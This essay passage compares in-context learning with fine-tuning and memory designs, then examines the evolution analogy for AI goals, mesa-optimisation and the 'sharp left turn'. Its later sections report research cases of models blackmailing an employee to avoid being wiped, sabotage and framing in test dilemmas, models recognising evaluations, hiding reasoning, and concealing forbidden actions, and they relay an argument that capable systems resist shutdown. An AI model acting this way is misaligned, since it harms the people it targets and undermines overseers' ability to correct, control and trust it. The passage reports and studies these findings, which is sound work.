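In another experiment, a model had to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, loosely based on calculus. In-context learning worked better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but more examples barely improved it, whereas fine-tuning improved steadily. This result is preliminary and comes from a single task, but it fits the idea that in-context learning is good for picking something up quickly, while a skill that takes long practice benefits from weight changes.

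Other comparisons have favoured fine-tuning. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, noted that earlier studies had compared models of different sizes. When they tested both methods on the same models, which had between 125 million and 30 billion weights, fine-tuned models could also generalise well to unfamiliar kinds of data. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both methods on artificial languages defined by grammatical rules. Fine-tuning worked better than putting 32 examples in the prompt when the test strings came from the language the model had learned. Different models also performed similarly after fine-tuning, while their in-context results varied widely.

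Fine-tuning works well when the test resembles the training examples, while in-context learning often works better when the model has to rearrange a few facts in a new way. If these differences persist in newer models, a long context cannot fully replace weight changes, nor can simple fine-tuning replace a context.

### How far agents get with fixed weights

Performance on long tasks is the clearest evidence that fixed weights are not a severe limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports recent results from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a system's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder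 tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The rate at which time horizons double is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend using different ways of handling uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

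METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes testing a model with a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its work. The procedure includes no training during or between attempts, so the agents seem to manage these tasks with fixed weights, relying on their context and any files they write. Some of the tasks require a good deal of learning along the way. In a long debugging task, for example, each repair can reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

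An agent can also waste its chance to learn. In several runs in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 spent most of its time on an automated script that made queries but failed to print the results, so they never entered its context and it learned nothing from them.

However, the time horizon was not designed to measure lifelong learning. METR makes its tasks self-contained and compares agents with newcomers to the project, such as freelance contractors. At the current pace, the horizon would pass 1,040 hours, or six months of full-time work, in about 19 months. Even then, METR would still be comparing agents with a newcomer given one very long task, not with an employee who already knew the company.

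The six attempts at each task are also independent, so the agent starts each one with no memory of the others. An agent using GPT-5 failed every attempt on about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours. A person who failed five times might succeed on the sixth by avoiding earlier mistakes. Testing whether an agent could do the same with its own notes would come closer to answering Patel's question about coaching.

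Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness in tasks that call for judgement could support Patel, since much of what people learn on the job is hard to check. But it may come from training instead of from a lack of lasting memory, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply where answers can't be checked automatically.

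### Loops between context and pretraining

Several designs try to give models a form of memory that changes more slowly than activations but faster than pretrained weights.

| Design | What changes | What remains when the context ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary context | Activations | Nothing, unless someone saves the text |
| Layers that learn during use | Some weights | Usually nothing |
| Nested learning | Several groups of weights, at different speeds | Depends on which groups the system resets |
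| Training on the model's own notes | Weights, in a separate training run | The new weights |
| External memory | Saved text or other records | The records |

#### Layers that learn during use

In test-time training, some of a network's weights keep changing as it reads. These weights act as a memory that links keys to values. A common update is the delta rule, which Chalmers's simulated evolution had rediscovered in 1990. With single numbers, it is:

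new memory = old memory − η × (old memory × key − value) × key

The part in brackets is the error in what the memory recalls, and η is the learning rate. Suppose the memory is 2, the key is 1, the value is 5 and η is 0.5. The memory recalls 2 × 1 = 2, which is 3 too low, so the update raises it to 3.5. If the same pair keeps coming up, the memory rises to 4.25 and then closer to 5. A simpler rule that just adds η × value × key each time would give 4.5 and then 7, which overshoots because the rule doesn't subtract what the memory already recalls. In a real network, the memory is a matrix or a small neural network, so it can hold many pairs.

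Behrouz and colleagues point out that these layers normally lose what they learned when the context is gone. They therefore classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning that uses weights. By itself, it gives a model a different kind of working memory but does not consolidate anything.

#### Nested learning

In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the MLP weights never change during use. Behrouz and colleagues fill the gap between these extremes with a series of MLPs that update at different intervals. An MLP with an interval of C tokens waits until it has processed C tokens, then makes one combined change:

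new weights = old weights − sum over the last C tokens of (η × slope of the loss at that token)

Over 8,192 tokens, an MLP that updates every 512 tokens changes 16 times, and one that updates every 2,048 tokens changes four times. The fast MLPs adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have learned. The slower ones may still hold it, and in some versions of the design they can pass it back through the fast MLPs' starting weights. In meta-learning terms, each slower level can act as an outer loop for the faster level above it.

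Models built this way, which Behrouz and colleagues call Hope, did better than ordinary in-context learning on three classification tasks in which new categories kept arriving. In the two-language test, adding three levels of memory almost restored the performance that in-context learning had achieved on each language separately. This is good evidence that intermediate memory reduces interference, although the test covered only two languages.

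One version of Hope was weak at exact recall. It replaced attention with layers that learn during use, so it had to compress the text instead of keeping keys and values for every token. When asked to pick out the right item among several in a text of 16,000 tokens, it succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary transformer. A version that kept attention and added the slower MLPs also scored 61%. The most practical design may therefore combine an exact short-term record with a compressed longer-term one.

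After being fine-tuned for the task, Hope also kept performing well on texts of up to 10 million tokens, about half of what the full-time reader would read in six months. But Behrouz and colleagues note that small models, including Hope, can do much worse without fine-tuning. They compared Hope with large models that had not been fine-tuned for the task, so the result does not show that Hope has a better general memory.

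#### Training on a model's own notes

A model can also use its context to produce training data for updating its weights. Lampinen and colleagues asked a model to rephrase and reverse each statement in the training data, and to draw inferences from combining a document with the others. They added the model's output to the data before fine-tuning. On the celebrity test, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the model with all the facts in its prompt, and on some other tests it did better.

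The notes contained no new facts, but they spelled out conclusions that ordinary fine-tuning had missed. This roughly resembles the replay stage of consolidation, because a fast system produces training material for a slow one. The method takes extra computation, and an incorrect inference could become a lasting mistake. Further training can also overwrite earlier knowledge, so the method would need testing over many rounds before it could count as lifelong learning.

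#### External memory

Notes, files and databases are the simplest option because the model's weights can stay fixed. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes a design inspired by Hope, in which each agent has a medium-term store of recent prompts and responses and a long-term store for those that seem frequent or important. Across 310 prompts, the system found a reusable response 47.7% of the time. Reusing responses saves computation but doesn't amount to getting better at new problems.

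### What lasting memory in animals implies for AI

Evolution produced learners that store lasting changes in their brains, which proves such learners are possible. But most animals had no good alternative, so this does not show that an AI system needs to work the same way. Fast learning in the practised mice faded within a day, and only humans can save their experience as text. A model can reread its notes, while an animal without synaptic changes would have to relearn almost everything.

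Rereading also has drawbacks. Six months of text would take up only about 100 megabytes, but the model would have to either process it again or store the 6.7 terabytes of keys and values computed from it. A separate copy of a 70-billion-weight model takes 140 gigabytes, about one-fiftieth of the space those keys and values need. If training could store the useful lessons in those weights, the model could use them in every later task without rereading the text.

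The biological theory of when flexibility evolves suggests which lessons a model should store in its weights. A model working at a company, for example, might store the company's programming conventions there but keep this week's list of bugs in its context. This is a hypothesis about efficient design, and the best division would depend on the resources each kind of memory required.

The comparison also suggests that training affects how well a model manages with notes alone. An outer loop improves only what its score reflects. Pretraining scores predictions within a document, so it doesn't directly reward notes that would help with a different task later. Reinforcement learning could reward them if the score depended on a whole series of tasks. Unlike changes to one model's weights, notes can also remain useful when a company replaces the model, because the new model can read them.

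## What the analogy implies about the goals of trained systems

A learner's goals can differ from the objective that shaped it. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet few people choose a meal or a partner in order to spread their genes. Some AI safety researchers take this as a warning that training an AI system on one objective could produce a system that pursues another.

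### The argument from evolution

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the argument its standard terms. Training has a base objective, the score that gradient descent improves. A trained network may also run a search of its own, comparing possible plans or actions by some standard represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its standard a mesa-objective, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The argument then runs roughly as follows:

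1. Selection scored our ancestors on inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of their genes they passed on, including through relatives.
2. It produced brains that plan towards other things, such as food, sex and friendship.
3. In ancestral environments, pursuing those things usually led to descendants, so selection had little to correct.
4. People then changed their environment. They could still plan well, but what they planned for led less reliably to descendants.
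5. Training also scores a system in a limited range of situations, where many different goals would earn the same score.
6. A trained system may therefore pursue a goal that its developers never intended, and the difference may appear only in new situations.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the last two steps with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would score equally well. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent would navigate just as skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

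"Risks from Learned Optimization" treats evolution as only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, proof that a trained system's goals can differ from the objective it was selected for. A product of optimisation need not have goals at all. A bottle cap keeps water in because someone designed it to, not because it searches for ways to do so, and most organisms, such as plants, simply follow heuristics that selection has favoured. Humans do have goals, but researchers would have to check whether a particular AI system does.

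### Contraception and the taste for sugar

Contraception fits the argument well. The desire for sex was once enough to produce children, and contraception lets people satisfy it without having any. But the mismatch is only partial, because many people also want children for their own sake. The species has also reproduced successfully so far, with more than 8 billion humans alive.

Selection may eventually narrow the gap. Suppose 1% of a population has an inherited wish for large families and averages 3 children, while everyone else averages 1.5. If children always took after their parents, the 1% would become a majority after seven generations, or about 175 years. Real preferences about family size are much less heritable, so the change would take longer. The outer loop is still running, but too slowly to change what anyone alive today wants.

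Sugar is a weaker example. A sweet tooth presumably led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and now it leads people to eat in ways that damage their health. Much of that damage comes after people have had their children, so a sweet tooth may now harm health more than it harms reproduction.

Nate Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that understanding why a desire evolved doesn't remove it. For example, people who learn that hunger helped their ancestors reproduce still want to enjoy meals rather than calculate their genetic fitness. An AI system could likewise understand exactly what its developers wanted without wanting it too.

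Both examples also depend on human inventions. Byrnes points out in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that people changed their own environment by adding birth control, ice cream and video games to the available options. If an AI system could invent new options too, tests in today's environment would not cover them.

### Why abilities might carry over when goals do not

Soares draws a stronger conclusion than Hubinger and colleagues. He expects some future system to become capable in areas far beyond its training and its alignment to fail at the same time. He calls this the "sharp left turn". Humans reached the Moon without having been selected for rocket engineering, but their new abilities did not make them care about genetic fitness.

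His explanation is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, while nothing comparable pulls a system towards the goals its developers prefer. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues that training can correct a wrong belief because it leads to wrong predictions, but that a wrong goal causes no such error if it produces the right behaviour in training.

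Soares adds that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. Developers might train a system to accept shutdown in many games and simulations, but it might still resist shutdown for this reason once it becomes capable enough.

One commenter on his post suggests, however, that a system could become very good at scientific reasoning long before it became very good at pursuing goals coherently, although the two may share some logical structure. Human history provides little evidence about this timing because it is a single case in which both had already evolved together.

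### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope argues that the human example does not show a trained system failing in a new environment. Evolution mostly shaped the brain's learning processes and reward circuits, and each person's behaviour then develops through learning. Someone who grew up eating ice cream learned in a different environment from an ancestral human, so comparing the two is more like comparing two training runs that use the same reward function in different environments. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the weights that produce a model's behaviour, and developers then deploy that same model.

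Pope explains the difference with an imaginary meta-learning program. Its outer loop searches for a reward function F that leads newly trained agents to score well on a separate criterion C. For humans, C would be the number of descendants, while F would reward things like sweetness and sex. If F stays the same but new agents grow up where sex need not lead to children, they can learn exactly what F rewards and still score badly on C.

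Evolution relied on such indirect rewards because an animal's descendants arrive too late and too rarely for it to learn from them as a reward. AI developers can choose rewards more freely. They can also watch a system during training and correct it, whereas natural selection cannot correct an animal during its lifetime.

Pope also disputes the parallel between AI development and the rapid growth of human abilities. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he attributes that growth to causes specific to evolution. He argues that culture let people pass on learning that had previously died with each individual, and that AI training has no comparable loss that a small change could fix.

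Defenders of the analogy reply that their argument requires only that a learned goal can differ from the target of selection. Many rules fit the same training data but give different results in new cases, whether the search adjusts genes or weights. Unless its inductive bias favours the intended rule, the learner will probably learn a different one.

Under that reply, the warning still stands, but evolution matters less to it. Whether a network learns to seek doors or red things depends on the training data and the inductive bias of gradient descent. The human example offers little evidence about either, so it can show that a mismatch is possible but not how likely one is.

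### Two places for a mismatch

Contraception implies different things about AI depending on which process corresponds to evolution. The table shows the human example under two of the possible correspondences. In the right-hand column, developers correspond to evolution.

| In humans | Training as evolution | Training as lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive success | The training objective | What the developers want |
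| Innate rewards, such as sweetness | Whatever guides the model's in-context learning | The training objective |
| An adult's goals | Goals the model forms in context | Goals the model has after training |

If training corresponds to evolution, people who use contraception are an example of learners that ignore the objective they were selected for. If training instead corresponds to lifetime learning, the gap between reproduction and innate rewards is more like developers mistakenly rewarding something other than what they want. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of avoiding that mistake outer alignment. Inner alignment is the separate problem of making a mesa-optimiser's own objective match the training objective.

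Byrnes prefers the comparison with lifetime learning, in which innate rewards shape what a person comes to want. Pope also thinks a person's upbringing is a better guide than evolution to how training shapes values. The comparison with upbringing gives some grounds for optimism, since children often adopt much of what their parents value. But parents who punish lying may raise a child who values honesty or one who takes care not to get caught, and the two can behave the same way at home.

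Rejecting the analogy with evolution does not remove the worry that trained systems will have unintended goals. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes expects very difficult inner alignment problems whether training is compared to evolution or to learning within a lifetime. In a later review, he remains mostly pessimistic and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems.

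### Can in-context learning acquire a goal?

If training corresponds to evolution, the closest parallel to human desires would be goals that a model develops through in-context learning. But a model can learn in context without developing goals. The coin learner, for example, changes its forecasts with every flip but has no preference for heads or tails.

Attention layers that imitate gradient descent come closer to being mesa-optimisers, because they reduce an error on the examples in their prompt. But training measured the same kind of error, and a network can reduce it without having any goal outside the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues define optimisers by their internal workings, so the maze transformer may not be one even if its choices look purposeful, because it could choose well without searching through routes.

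Language models can also take goals from a prompt. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sometimes behaved badly. In one, the prompt gives the model the goal of serving American interests. The model then learns from emails that an employee plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Models that blackmailed the employee often reasoned that being wiped would stop them from pursuing their goal.

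In that case, the prompt supplied the goal, and the model reasoned that avoiding the wipe would serve that goal. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. This is evidence that context can change what a model pursues, but not that in-context learning produced a lasting goal of its own.

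A more direct test could adapt the red-door example. Researchers could fill a long prompt with records of rewarded choices in which every rewarded door is red, then offer the model a blue door and a red object. If the model chose the red object, it might only have guessed wrong about the task. The evidence that it had a goal would be stronger if it kept seeking red things after a correction in the prompt, and found ways of reaching them that were not in the records.

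### How alignment training generalises

Developers can measure whether training in one set of situations changes behaviour in another, so they no longer have to rely on evolution to find out. Kutasov and colleagues trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material, then tested them on three dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
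|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The examples in the second and third rows all showed the model acting well, and the two sets differed mainly in how fully the model explained its choice. This resembles the problem of the red doors, since a model could behave well for many different reasons, and stating the reasons may narrow down which ones apply.

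The advice data worked even though the person, not the AI, faced the dilemma. A model trained on it also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on the lookalike dilemmas. The quality of the answers mattered greatly. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave and why, and without that step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

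In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, along with stories of AIs behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories did not have to be about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

The original failure also had a different cause from the one in the evolution argument. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the later stages of training had encouraged blackmail, but concluded that the problem was mainly what those stages left out. Safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so when the model had to act by itself with software tools, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about fictional AIs. Evolution has no equivalent of stories about how its products might behave, and developers can add better stories.

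Other results show alignment training carrying over to new situations. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure these problems.

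Results from other Anthropic models are less encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on dilemmas similar to the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions.

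These findings are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training fixed behaviour only in situations similar to those in the training data. They support premise 5, that a system can behave well in training and badly elsewhere. But they also show that alignment can generalise, and that how well it does depends heavily on the choice of training data.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, similarly considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Soares had said in advance that better scores on alignment tests would not reassure him, because he expected them to improve before the sharp left turn. Experiments on current models therefore cannot refute Soares's prediction, although they can show which training methods fail long before that point.

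A low misalignment score can also mean that a model has recognised the test. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to be 0% misaligned in some evaluations because it recognised them as tests. A model's written reasoning may not reveal this, since Lindsey reports that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. His team therefore wants to monitor the models' internal activations, which could help distinguish a model that has learned the intended goal from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test.
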